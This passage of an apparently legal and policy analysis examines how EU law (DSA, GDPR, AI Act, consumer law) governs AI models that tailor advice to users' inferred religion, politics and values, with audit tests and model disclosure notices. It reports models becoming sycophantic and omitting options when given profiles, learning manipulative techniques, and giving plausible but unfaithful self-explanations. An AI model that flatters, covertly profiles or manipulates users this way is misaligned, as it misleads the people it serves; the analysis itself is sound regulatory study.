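A stricter design would answer each question in isolation, like Meta's search results based only on the words typed. The software would send the model only the current message. No profile could build up, but the model could still respond to hints about the user in that message. The user would also lose the ability to have a conversation. If someone asked "What would that cost me?" after getting advice about leaving a job, the model would not have the earlier messages it needed to interpret "that". People would probably adapt by writing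 longer questions with more personal details, which would restore some of the hints the design was meant to remove.

A company could limit isolation to the web search, where Article 38 most clearly applies, and the user would still have a normal conversation. The assistant would use the conversation to work out that a follow-up question is about carers' allowances in Ireland, then search for those words and rank the pages without any other information about the user. The model that writes the search query has seen everything, so it might add a word such as "Christian" unprompted, but an auditor could find this in the logs.

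Alternatively, the assistant could apply the same values to every user while still considering what they say about their circumstances. It might tell a user with no savings to be more careful about resigning, because money is relevant to the decision, but it would not give family duty more weight because the user seems religious. A company would probably have to train the model to do this, since Yan and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore demographics sometimes increased stereotyping.

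An assistant with fixed values does not adapt them to the user, but it could still profile people for other purposes, such as recommending films, so fixed values satisfy Article 38 only in combination with another design, such as turning memory off. The values also have to be the same everywhere. TikTok's non-profiled feed uses the user's rough location to find popular videos, which involves little judgment about the person. But an assistant that stressed tradition for users in Poland and self-direction for users in Sweden would be guessing each person's values from their country. Users whose priorities differ from the standard set lose the most from fixed values.

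In the last design, the user writes down what matters to them, and the assistant relies on that text alone for information about their values. Pershan and McCrosky favor this kind of explicit control for social media, although they say it would go beyond what the DSA requires. They concede that a system can still make unintended inferences from explicit signals, but users at least provide those signals knowingly.

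To avoid profiling, the company would have to keep what users declare separate from everything else it knows about them. The Facebook controls that Meta announced in October 2026 do not do this. People can describe their interests in their own words, but Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that Meta combines those instructions with existing signals. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks what should happen when an instruction conflicts with later behavior. In one of Trattner's examples, someone reads about an illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it, and keeps seeing the subject after the friend gets good news. An assistant that relies only on declared values has to follow the instruction, because letting behavior override it would mean drawing a conclusion about the person from that behavior.

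The assistant must also avoid inferring more from a declaration than the user stated. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu put four political opinions into ChatGPT's custom instructions, its answers changed on other subjects too. If a user declares that family comes first and the assistant infers a view on border security, it is profiling, even though the user wrote the original text. The main drawback for users is the effort of declaring their values. Some will forget to update what they wrote years ago. Many will declare nothing, so an assistant that relies on declared values also needs a default for them.

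The most workable approach for an assistant that has to comply soon seems to be turning memory off, running web searches without drawing on the user's profile, and letting users declare their values if they want to. The assistant would still make guesses about the user within a session, which the company would have to reduce through training and then test for.

### How an auditor could check

The basic test is to ask the same question from accounts with different histories. An auditor could spend a month discussing church and family from one account and travel and promotions from another, then select the non-profiled option on both and ask whether to leave a job to care for a parent. Each design needs its own version of this test:

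| Design | What the auditor varies | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | Earlier conversations | The typical answer in a new chat |
| Isolated questions | Earlier messages in the same chat | The exact text the model receives |
| Fixed values | Earlier conversations, and irrelevant hints in the current one | The weight given to each consideration |
| Declared values only | Everything except the declaration | The typical answer on every subject |

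Isolated questions are the easiest to verify, because the auditor can compare the model's inputs without interpreting its answers. For declared values, the auditor should also change the declaration and check that the relevant answers change, because the setting may not work. Pershan and McCrosky cite a Mozilla study that found YouTube's feedback tools gave users no meaningful control.

The other tests require many replies to rule out chance. Suppose the assistant advises one account to stay in the job in 60% of its replies and the other in 50%. If the auditor collects n replies from each account, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

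√(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.5 × 0.5/n).

With 20 replies from each, this is about 16 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. With 400 from each, it is 3.5 points, and chance would rarely produce a 10-point gap. The auditor should also compare two accounts with the same history, to check that the test finds no difference between them.

An assistant could treat groups differently without storing labels such as "religious", so searching the company's database for them would not be enough. Pershan and McCrosky give the example of an advertising system that knows only the length of its users' hair. If it learns that people with short hair click on an advertisement more often, it will show that advertisement mostly to men, without having recorded anyone's gender. To detect this, someone has to know the users' gender. Test accounts partly solve the problem, because the auditor decides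 which group each account appears to belong to and no real user has to disclose anything. But invented users may behave less naturally than real ones, so volunteers with genuine histories would also help.

Background profiling needs another test. The auditor could turn on the non-profiled option, mention some unusual facts, such as a grandmother who kept bees in Tartu, then switch profiling on and ask questions where those facts might be relevant. If the assistant brings up the bees, it has kept information it should not have used. If it doesn't, the company may still be storing the information, so the auditor also needs access to internal records. The DSA's annual independent audits could provide that access, although Olaizola Rosenblat points out that companies select their own auditors.

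### The default still favors some values

An assistant that passed all these tests would still express values in its answers. Without information about the user, it relies on the priorities that its developers chose or that emerged from training. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's example of the artist's residency, the model without a user profile advised staying with the family, which favors care over achievement. An ambitious user who turned profiling off would get the same advice as everyone else.

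Social media feeds without profiling are not neutral either. A chronological feed favors people who post often, and TikTok's non-personalized feed favors videos that are already popular. But users can understand "newest first" and allow for its effects. An assistant's default priorities are much harder to describe, and even its developers may not know exactly how it weighs duty against ambition in a particular answer.

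An assistant could give the main reasons on each side and leave the user to weigh them. That would make the default less directive, but the assistant would still decide which reasons to include, and a user who wanted a clear recommendation would not get one. Article 38 does not regulate this choice, because a default that is the same for everyone, however one-sided, involves no profiling.

The default affects how a company should label the two options. If it called the non-profiled assistant "neutral" or "unbiased", people might trust its advice more than they should. "Same priorities for everyone" would be more accurate, and a link to a description of those priorities would let users judge whether they share them.

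## What must users be told about the tailoring?

EU law requires a company to tell users that they are talking to an AI and, in general terms, that the company profiles them. None of the three main laws clearly requires it to say, alongside a particular answer, that someone else would have received different advice. The DSA covers how a recommender system works in general, the GDPR covers what a company does with one person's data, and the AI Act covers telling users that they are dealing with an AI.

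### Three layers of disclosure

Article 27 of the DSA requires an online platform to explain the main parameters of its recommender systems in plain language in its terms and conditions. The platform must name the most important criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. If it offers several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, in the same part of the interface where they see the recommendations. Vicinanza's *User Autonomy and Algorithmic Recommendations under the Digital Services Act* describes one of the law's main purposes as correcting the imbalance of information between platforms and the public. Article 27 may not bind a service that is only a search engine, but an assistant's maker could follow it anyway.

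The text a company publishes under Article 27 is the same for every user, so it cannot explain an individual answer. A company might write that the current message counts most, followed by earlier messages and then saved memories, because recent statements are more likely to reflect what the user wants now. It would have to test whether its model actually weighs them in that order.

The GDPR requires disclosures that are more specific to the user. When a company collects data from the user, Article 13 requires it to inform them at that moment. Article 14 covers data from other sources, and the Court of Justice has held that these include data the company generates itself. A guess about a user's religion is data of this kind. Article 14 requires the company to name the categories of data it holds, and if it uses the data to communicate with the person, it must name them by the first such communication.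 The company behind version D should therefore tell users that it infers their religion and political views, at the latest when it first gives an answer based on them. A statement that it uses chats "to improve your experience" would not be enough.

| Origin of the answer | Article 27 DSA, where it applies | GDPR notice in advance | GDPR access on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: declared in the settings | Settings affect what comes first | The company uses stated values to tailor answers | The text in the settings |
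| B: a note in memory | Saved notes affect what comes first, and how much they count | The company keeps notes from chats, for what purpose and how long | The notes, including any wording the system added |
| C: a remark in the session | Earlier messages affect what comes first | The company uses the conversation to write its answers | The messages, if the company still holds them |
| D: a guess about the user's group | Guesses about the user affect what comes first | The company infers religion and politics, and how this changes its answers | The label or score, if one exists |

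The AI Act requires the same disclosure for all four versions. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) has required companies to design assistants so that people know they are interacting with an AI. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice concerns the "artificial, non-human nature" of what the user is talking to. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, with reminders in riskier settings such as health advice or AI companions. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, although Article 27 of the DSA requires its own disclosure to appear there.

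Under the guidelines, personalization is one factor in deciding whether it is obvious to the user that they are talking to an AI, in which case no notice is necessary. An assistant that adapts very well to its user may seem more human, so its maker is less likely to qualify for that exception. But the maker still doesn't have to mention the adaptation.

The AI Act requires a different notice when a company uses biometric data to sort people into categories. If a voice assistant guesses a user's age band from the sound of their voice, Article 50(3) generally requires the company using the system to tell the user that the system is operating, but not why. This notice isn't required if the assistant makes the same guess from typed text.

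The European Commission also notes that consumer law applies separately. Traders must describe the main characteristics of a service before a consumer signs up, and for a subscription chatbot or virtual coach these may include the use of AI. Tailoring is arguably a main characteristic too if a coach's advice depends heavily on it, though the guidelines do not say so.

### The right to an explanation

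In the case that led to the leading ruling on explanations, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed CK as not creditworthy enough. When CK asked how the assessment worked, the agency supplied a score that indicated very good credit and said it had given certain personal data "equal weighting".

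Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used.

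An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of other scores so that CK could check the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be a clear enough explanation. A company still cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason for refusing to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result.

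The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would expose a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An AI company might use this procedure to protect the exact text of its instructions to the model. It would find it much harder to keep secret that it infers users' religion, since users need to know this to exercise their other rights.

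Users have a right to this explanation only if there is an automated decision under Article 22, and most advice falls outside that article. For other profiling, the EDPB's consultation draft repeats earlier guidance that explaining the logic is "good practice" and that the company must in any case tell users enough to make the processing fair. It also cites Recital 60 of the GDPR, under which people should be told that profiling is taking place and what its consequences are. So a user can probably demand an explanation of the logic if the assistant hides full-time jobs because it assumes the user is a mother, but probably not if it gives advice that stresses family duty.

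### Explaining what happens inside a neural network

A credit agency chooses the calculation behind its scores, but when an assistant adapts through its activations, nobody has chosen the factors or how much each one counts. The company can still explain what information it gave the model and what it trained or instructed the model to do. It can also test how the answer changes when that information changes.

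Some designs make the tailoring easy to explain. In the worked example of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method, the system stressed the two highest-scoring values, tradition and caring, and self-direction came third at +0.1. The company could tell that user that if caring had scored below +0.1, the system would have stressed self-direction instead. The user would then know why the system stressed those two values, though not how the model turned them into sentences.

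For version D, the company would have to run an experiment, such as generating the answer 200 times with the remark about the church supper and 200 times without it. If the model put family duty first in 70% of the replies with the remark and 45% of those without, the company could truthfully say that the remark made this emphasis more likely, because such a gap would very rarely occur by chance.

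The company could not yet say that the model took the user for a religious conservative, because any mention of a shared meal might have the same effect. It could test this by replacing the mention of a church supper with a village supper, and then with a Bible study group. If only the religious remarks changed the answer, there would be much stronger evidence for an explanation based on religion. A company is unlikely to run these tests for every answer, but it could test common kinds of hint in advance and test individual answers only when a user challenges something important.

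Asking the assistant why it answered as it did is easier, but its reply is newly generated text, not a record of the earlier computation, and may give a plausible reason that had no influence on the answer. A company that passed that reason on unchecked would risk repeating Dun & Bradstreet's mistake, because "equal weighting" also sounded plausible.

### What an access request should return

Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, even if the company has made no decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court said that CK could use the right of access to obtain the credit profile if the agency had withheld it. The same right should cover an assistant's profile of its user.

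When a user requests a copy of their personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR, saved memories and generated summaries are the clearest examples of what the company must include, because they are text about an identifiable user. The copy must include the system's conclusions as well as what the user said, and the user most needs to check the conclusions. It must also include stored group labels and value scores. The EU's Court of Justice stressed that everything a company provides under Article 15 must be intelligible, so a label such as "segment 14" would need an explanation.

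Internal representations are harder to provide. A company cannot copy activations that no longer exist when a user asks for a copy, but other representations last longer. A memory system may store a searchable numerical version of each note, and a developer may train an adapter on one person's history. Both relate to a particular user, so there is a good argument that they are personal data. But a file of several million numbers would be meaningless to the user. A description of what the adapter has learned would be more useful, though a court might not accept it as a substitute for the copy.

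The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a complaint against OpenAI. In June 2023, a user asked the company for the categories of data it had processed, all personal data used in training, and the names of third parties that had supplied or received data. The user also asked whether OpenAI considered any of its processing to fall under Article 22. The user was dissatisfied with the response and complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to Ireland.

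In October 2024, 16 months after the request, OpenAI provided a copy of the data it held, the categories, details of sharing, its retention policy and more information about training. The record lists no answer on Article 22. OpenAI said it could not find everything about one person in its training data because the data are not organized or indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, but did not find the user's email address. It also promised to filter the user's verified data out of future training and not to train on content from the account.

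The user had objected that OpenAI still did not make personal data easy to access, but did not reply when the Data Protection Commission asked whether the outcome was acceptable. The Commission therefore treated the complaint as settled and made no legal finding. Its record does not mention memories, summaries or group labels. OpenAI's argument about the missing index would be much weaker for these kinds of data, because a company that uses a memory to personalize an account must be able to find it. Olejnik (2023) had also complained to the Polish authority that OpenAI failed to give access, in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*.

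Companies can sometimes refuse an access request. iubenda's *DPO Newsletter* reports a Court of Justice ruling that even a first request can be abusive if the person makes it mainly to build a claim for damages. Someone who wants to know whether an assistant has labeled them religious is using the right of access for its normal purpose.

### A notice for version D

A company whose assistant stores guesses about religion and politics could show this before it makes any:

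> You are talking to an AI made by [company]. If you agree, it will guess your religion and political views from what you write. It will use these guesses to choose which considerations to stress in its advice and what tone to take. Your current chat counts more than older notes because it is more likely to be up to date. We delete the guesses after 30 days. You can see, correct or delete them, or withdraw your agreement, under Personalization. The guesses may be wrong. [Agree] [Don't agree] [Full privacy notice and how to complain]

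It could then add a line to an answer that the guess had affected:

> This answer puts family duty first partly because you mentioned a church supper, and we guessed that you are a religious conservative. [See the answer without this guess]

| Part of the text | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| The user is talking to an AI | Article 50(1) AI Act |
| What the company guesses, why, for how long, and the user's rights | Articles 13 and 14 GDPR |
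| The choice to agree or not | Explicit consent under Article 9 GDPR |
| What counts more, and why | Article 27 DSA, if it applies |
| The warning that guesses may be wrong | No specific rule, though the GDPR's fairness principle supports it |
| The explanation beside the answer | None, unless the answer is an Article 22 decision |
| The link to an answer without the guess | None |

The full privacy notice would contain the other details the GDPR requires, such as who else receives the data. If the guess about the user exists only inside the model, the company cannot offer to show or correct it, and the notice should say so.

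The voluntary line beside the answer would probably help users most, because it appears when they can act on it. But the Commission's guidelines warn of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing messages they see too often, so the company should add the line only where its tests show a real effect. The line could also reveal the user's religion to anyone looking at the screen, a risk the company could reduce by hiding the details until the user taps a small marker.

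### Advertisements and context hints

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and introduced them in 31 European markets on August 24. They appear below answers for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. TNW's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* reports that advertising reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in under 200 days.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers cannot see users' chats or influence the answers, and users can select "About this ad" to learn why an ad appeared. OpenAI does not place ads near sensitive topics, and gives health and politics as examples but not religion. When personalized ads are on, the signals used to choose them include memories and "personalized model responses". An answer that stresses family duty because of a guess about the user's religion could therefore influence the ad below it.

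The initial European launch did not include personalized advertising. Advertisements there still depend on the current conversation, and the company should explain whether that conversation includes the assistant's tailored replies.

Article 39, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, will require OpenAI to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements once the added DSA duties apply to ChatGPT. Each advertisement must stay in the archive until a year after it last ran, and its entry must show the content, who paid, when it ran and how many people it reached. If the advertiser meant it for "one or more particular groups of recipients", the entry must also give the main parameters used to target them.

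It is unclear whether those parameters include context hints, in which advertisers describe the conversations, topics or keywords their product may be relevant to. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that the archive should list these hints because they would show whether a company can ask for its advertisements to appear when people describe health symptoms or family problems. She thinks OpenAI may object that the hints describe conversations, not groups of people. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes that the Commission has already received questions about the transparency and targeting of ChatGPT's advertisements.

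OpenAI's guidance supports both sides. *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* says that hints are not "targeting rules" and do not guarantee that an advertisement will reach particular conversations or audiences. But it also tells advertisers to describe "who it helps", and its example, running shoes "for beginners training for their first 5K", identifies a group of people.

The lack of a guarantee is a weak argument for leaving hints out, because Article 39 concerns whom the advertisement was intended for, not whether it reached them. OpenAI should have to list a hint that describes a group, such as "daughters caring for a mother with dementia", but a hint that describes a subject, such as "nursing homes in Cork", may fall outside the rule. Sorting thousands of hints into these two types would be slow and open to dispute, so publishing all of them would be simpler. The Commission could settle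 the matter by issuing guidelines under Article 39.

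## When does tailoring become unlawful manipulation?

Under the EU's AI Act, tailoring becomes unlawful manipulation only if it distorts a person's decisions and is likely to cause significant harm. Most advice tailored to a user's values does not meet both conditions. Consumer law does not require significant harm, but it covers only commercial decisions, so it rarely applies to advice about family, morals or voting.

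### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to anyone who sells, supplies or professionally uses an AI system. It bans a system that meets three conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques materially distort someone's behavior. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
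- That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices* explain each condition. The Commission dated the final version July 29, 2025, almost six months after it approved the draft. It wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because violations carry the AI Act's highest fines.

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness. The Commission's examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice and "misdirection", which draws attention to some content so that the person overlooks other content. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. One example is a system that uses personal data to write messages for an individual that are persuasive enough to cause significant harm. Deceptive techniques use false or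 misleading information.

The ban can apply even if the company did not intend any of this. A model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because human raters rewarded them. But the ban does not apply if the manipulative behavior is merely incidental and the company has taken appropriate measures to prevent harm.

It matters how the assistant learned the values behind its answer about family duty. Version A relies on values the user declared, so it resembles the Commission's example of lawful persuasion, a system that makes personalized recommendations using transparent algorithms, user preferences and user controls. In version D, the user does not know that the system has guessed their religion and politics. The Commission considers two things typical of manipulation: hidden influence, and an aim to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense. A company that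 uses a hidden guess to give advice it believes will suit the user shows only the first sign. It would show both if it had trained the assistant to stress whatever keeps each user paying. No rule requires the company to disclose the guess beside the answer, but doing so would make its case for lawful persuasion much stronger.

### What would the user have decided otherwise?

Authorities normally judge whether a system distorts behavior by considering the average member of the group it targets. The European Commission lets them consider a specific person instead when the manipulation is highly tailored. This suits assistants that adapt to each user's values, since an answer that misleads one user may be harmless to another.

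It is harder to determine what the user would have decided without the tailoring. In the artist's residency example, an ambitious user might well have stayed with the family after reading the standard answer. But the standard answer also favors certain values, so a different decision does not show that tailoring impaired the user's judgment. The tailoring may have brought the decision closer to what the user wanted.

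A better test is the Commission's definition of an informed decision, which requires people to understand the available options and the risks and benefits of each. A user can still weigh the alternatives if an assistant mentions family duty first, but may not be able to if it omits an important option or risk.

Suppose an assistant guesses that a user is a religious conservative and urges them to resign to care for a parent, without mentioning that they would lose most of their pension by resigning now. If the company's tests had shown that the assistant often omits financial risks for such users, and it had done nothing, the company could hardly call the omission incidental. This case could meet all three conditions.

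### How much harm is significant?

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable those people are. Losing a pension could qualify, but regretting a weekend spent with relatives would not. In an example from the European Commission, the ban does not apply to a companion chatbot that is more engaging because it seems human, as long as it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

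In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) argues that the AI Act is unlikely to prevent harm that builds up over long relationships with chatbots. For example, a chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook argues that telling people they are talking to an AI does not solve this, and cites evidence that such labels can even increase trust.

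The Commission explicitly counts psychological harm toward the requirement of significant harm and accepts that it can accumulate. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumer organization, tested the companion chatbots Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. They argue that the requirement often excludes psychological harm, which overstates the problem. But Krook and the clinic are right that such harm would be difficult to prove. A company can point to a divorce or a lost job as the real cause of a user's depression, and the Commission does not hold companies responsible for outside events they could not foresee.

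About a year after the ban took effect in February 2025, no authority had announced any action under Article 5, according to another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series.

### Which vulnerabilities count?

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must still distort behavior and be likely to cause significant harm, but an authority need not show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. Legislators assumed these people are already less able to protect themselves.

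The European Commission gives several examples involving chatbots. A therapeutic chatbot could exploit users' intellectual disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Another chatbot could simulate human emotions so that children become unhealthily attached to it. A third could adapt to its users, detect discontent among those who are migrants, and push them toward extremist views and violence.

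Article 5(1)(b) does not list religion or political opinion, but Recital 29 of the Act gives religious minorities as an example of people in a specific social or economic situation. An assistant that exploited the insecure position of a small religious community could therefore fall under the ban. One that exploited the beliefs of a country's religious majority, or targeted supporters of a political party, probably would not. Article 5(1)(a) could still apply if the system used manipulative techniques on either group.

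The Commission also excludes loneliness and grievances, because anyone can experience them. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC object that lonely people are among the main targets of companion chatbots. The distinction seems artificial for an assistant that learns about each user, since it can exploit a recent bereavement as easily as a permanent disability. Some US states have laws specifically for companion chatbots, but the EU does not.

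Unintended bias, such as worse advice to poor users caused by an assistant's training data, is not automatically exploitation, because the assistant has not targeted those users. The Commission takes a stricter view if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against such a group and is likely to cause significant harm, but does not fix the system. A company that tests its assistant for group differences, as the DSA may require, therefore has to act on serious problems it finds.

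### What consumer law and Article 25 DSA add

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the EU's general law on unfair treatment of consumers, prohibits misleading and aggressive practices. Such a practice is unlawful if it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision", such as buying or canceling something, that they would not otherwise have taken. Authorities do not have to prove that anyone changed their mind or suffered significant harm. The Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead consumers if the way it is presented distorts their decisions.

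An assistant might infer that a user feels guilty about a parent and present a €20-a-month subscription as something a good child would buy. The user's loss is probably too small for the AI Act to apply, but the UCPD could. The UCPD could also apply if an assistant misleads users to keep them chatting, because 2021 guidance treats a decision to continue using a service as a transactional decision.

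A test based on the average consumer is still hard to apply to messages tailored to one person. The UCPD has a separate test for groups that are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the Court held in *Compass Banca* (2024) that an average consumer can have cognitive biases. But it is unclear whether the directive prohibits a message that would mislead only one person. The directive also does not cover purely personal choices, such as whether to forgive a sibling.

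Article 25 of the DSA, which covers decisions that are not commercial, prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that manipulates users or materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that how this article relates to the AI Act's bans still needs to be clarified. Article 25 does not apply to practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers, and it may not bind ChatGPT as a search engine. Article 25 is also better suited to menus, buttons and defaults than to the sentences in an answer. The Dutch ruling on Meta's feeds, for example, concerned how the apps hid and reset an option.

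| Rule | Whom it binds | Decisions covered | Significant harm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) AI Act | Providers and professional users of AI | Any | Yes |
| Article 5(1)(b) AI Act | Providers and professional users of AI | Any, if the system exploits a listed vulnerability | Yes |
| UCPD | Businesses dealing with consumers | Commercial | No |
| Article 25 DSA | Online platforms | Any by the platform's users, unless the UCPD or GDPR covers the practice | No |

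### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the UCPD. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would turn the directive's rules into a regulation that applies directly in every member state and add nearly twenty specific obligations. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, so the UCPD still applies.

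The proposal covers manipulative design, addictive features, personalized prices and AI agents that act on people's behalf (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). The Commission estimates that the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, welcomes much of the text but argues that it still leaves too much responsibility with users.

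*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), a statement from the technology trade association CCIA, makes the opposite complaint, that the proposal duplicates existing law despite the Commission's promise to cut red tape. There is some overlap for platforms, which already have to follow Article 25. But consumer law also binds businesses that are not platforms, so a ban on manipulative design could close a gap for assistants that count only as search engines.

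The new act is less certain to do much about advice personalized to a user's values, because personalized prices and purchases by AI agents are commercial, while advice about caring for a parent usually isn't. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) finds valuable ideas in the proposal but says that parts of it need clarification. It leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough where AI agents are involved.

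### Does personalization change what people do?

The best evidence on repeated use comes from *Tailored to you*, in which Google DeepMind researchers followed 992 people for five days. Each day, the participants talked with an AI model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that knew nothing about them, one that received summaries of their earlier chats, or one that received a summary of a survey they had filled in.

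All three groups felt closer to the model as the days went by, and personalization did not significantly change this. Personalization also did not make people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. The memory group did accept slightly more plausible suggestions than the group without personalization, by 0.17 standard deviations. This means a random member of the memory group would accept more of them than a random member of the other group about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

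After the first session, both personalized groups were 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations less inclined to follow the advice, respectively. The memory model had no earlier sessions to draw on that day, so its instructions to personalize may alone have caused this. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

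The results on persuasion are mixed. *Tailored to you* summarizes a study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who used prompting, fine-tuning and a personalized reward model to tailor arguments to people's demographic details or initial opinions. Personalization had a small effect compared with the choice of model, its later training and the rhetorical strategy in the prompt.

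Matz and colleagues (2024) found a clearer benefit when ChatGPT matched messages to people's psychological profiles, such as personality or political ideology. People found these messages more persuasive and were willing to pay more for products. The two studies are hard to compare directly because they personalized with different information and measured different outcomes. A value profile is more like the psychological profiles Matz and colleagues used than like demographic details, so Hackenburg and colleagues' result may not apply to assistants that adapt to a user's values.

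Changes in the answers themselves are much larger than these effects on people. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used their new benchmark, PRISK, to test 13 models with and without a user profile and memories. For questions seeking advice, they collected the options that would be useful to a particular user. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of these options without any information about the user and 34.2% with a profile. Which options disappeared depended partly on the user's gender, age and physical health, often in line with stereotypes.

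The models also agreed with users more. On a scale where 100 means no sign of excessive agreement, GPT-5.4's score fell from 76.2 to 10.3 when it received a profile. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides.

Asking the model to consider first whether it needed the profile helped only a little with missing options. With both a profile and memories, GPT-5.4-mini's share rose from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% when it had no information about the user. The tests used invented memories and mostly automatic scoring, although human reviewers agreed with the scoring in 84% to 90% of cases. Newer models may do better.

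### Could these effects meet the legal thresholds?

None of these average effects on people comes close to significant harm. Tailoring could still breach the AI Act, because an effect on one person can meet the Act's test, and a small average can hide a large effect on a few people. Many small effects, however, do not add up to a breach. The earlier illustration for ChatGPT search assumed roughly 427,000 value conflicts a month. If tailoring changed the decision in 1% of them, it would affect about 4,270 decisions a month. The European Commission treats scale as relevant, but also expects the effect on each individual to be material and significant.

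The missing options in PRISK are the strongest evidence for a possible case under Article 5(1)(a), since people cannot make an informed decision about options they have never heard of. An authority would still have to link a missing option to a harmful decision, which could be difficult because the user might have already known about the option, asked a follow-up question or consulted someone else. The UCPD would require showing only that the omission was likely to change a purchase, so a case about tailored insurance advice, for example, would be much easier to bring.

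### Elections

An assistant that changes someone's vote does not obviously cause any of the harms that Article 5 covers. The Commission mentions wider harm to society mainly as something that accompanies harm to individuals. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens under Article 22 of the GDPR without causing significant harm under the AI Act. Consumer law does not cover influence on a vote, because a vote is not a transactional decision.

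The AI Act deals with elections more directly in its rules on high-risk systems. Point 8(b) of Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. High-risk systems are lawful, but their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight, among other duties.

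Whether a system is high-risk under point 8(b) depends on the purpose the provider gives it in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general assistant is therefore not high-risk just because its answers happen to shift votes. If a party turns a general model into a chatbot designed to win over voters, the chatbot is likely to be high-risk, and the party may take on the provider's duties for it.

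Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk, however, because the system must first fall under Annex III. A general assistant that builds value profiles to improve its advice about work and family usually falls outside it.

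Nannini (2025), in *From Categorical to Contextual*, argues that this automatic treatment of profiling confuses processing someone's data with influencing their behavior, ignores differences in risk, and encourages companies to choose opaque systems that avoid profiling over transparent personalization. Nannini would instead consider how much weight the output has in a decision, whether the outcome can be reversed, how transparent the system is, and how much control users have.

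The criticism is weak when applied to a party's persuasive chatbot, which would struggle to qualify for the exemption even without profiling. It is more convincing for a voting-advice tool that asks people about their values and shows which parties agree with them. Matching people's values to parties is probably profiling, so if point 8(b) covers such a tool at all, the tool is always high-risk, even if users supply every answer themselves and can see how it calculates the match. But Nannini's test would require a judgment about each system, and a party could exploit the resulting uncertainty during a short campaign.

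The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but this year's amendments to the AI Act postponed them to December 2, 2027, after France's presidential election in spring 2027. Until those duties apply, the DSA's risk assessment requirement is the main EU rule that makes a company examine how a general assistant affects voters, and it applies only to designated services such as ChatGPT.

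## May an assistant treat groups of users differently?

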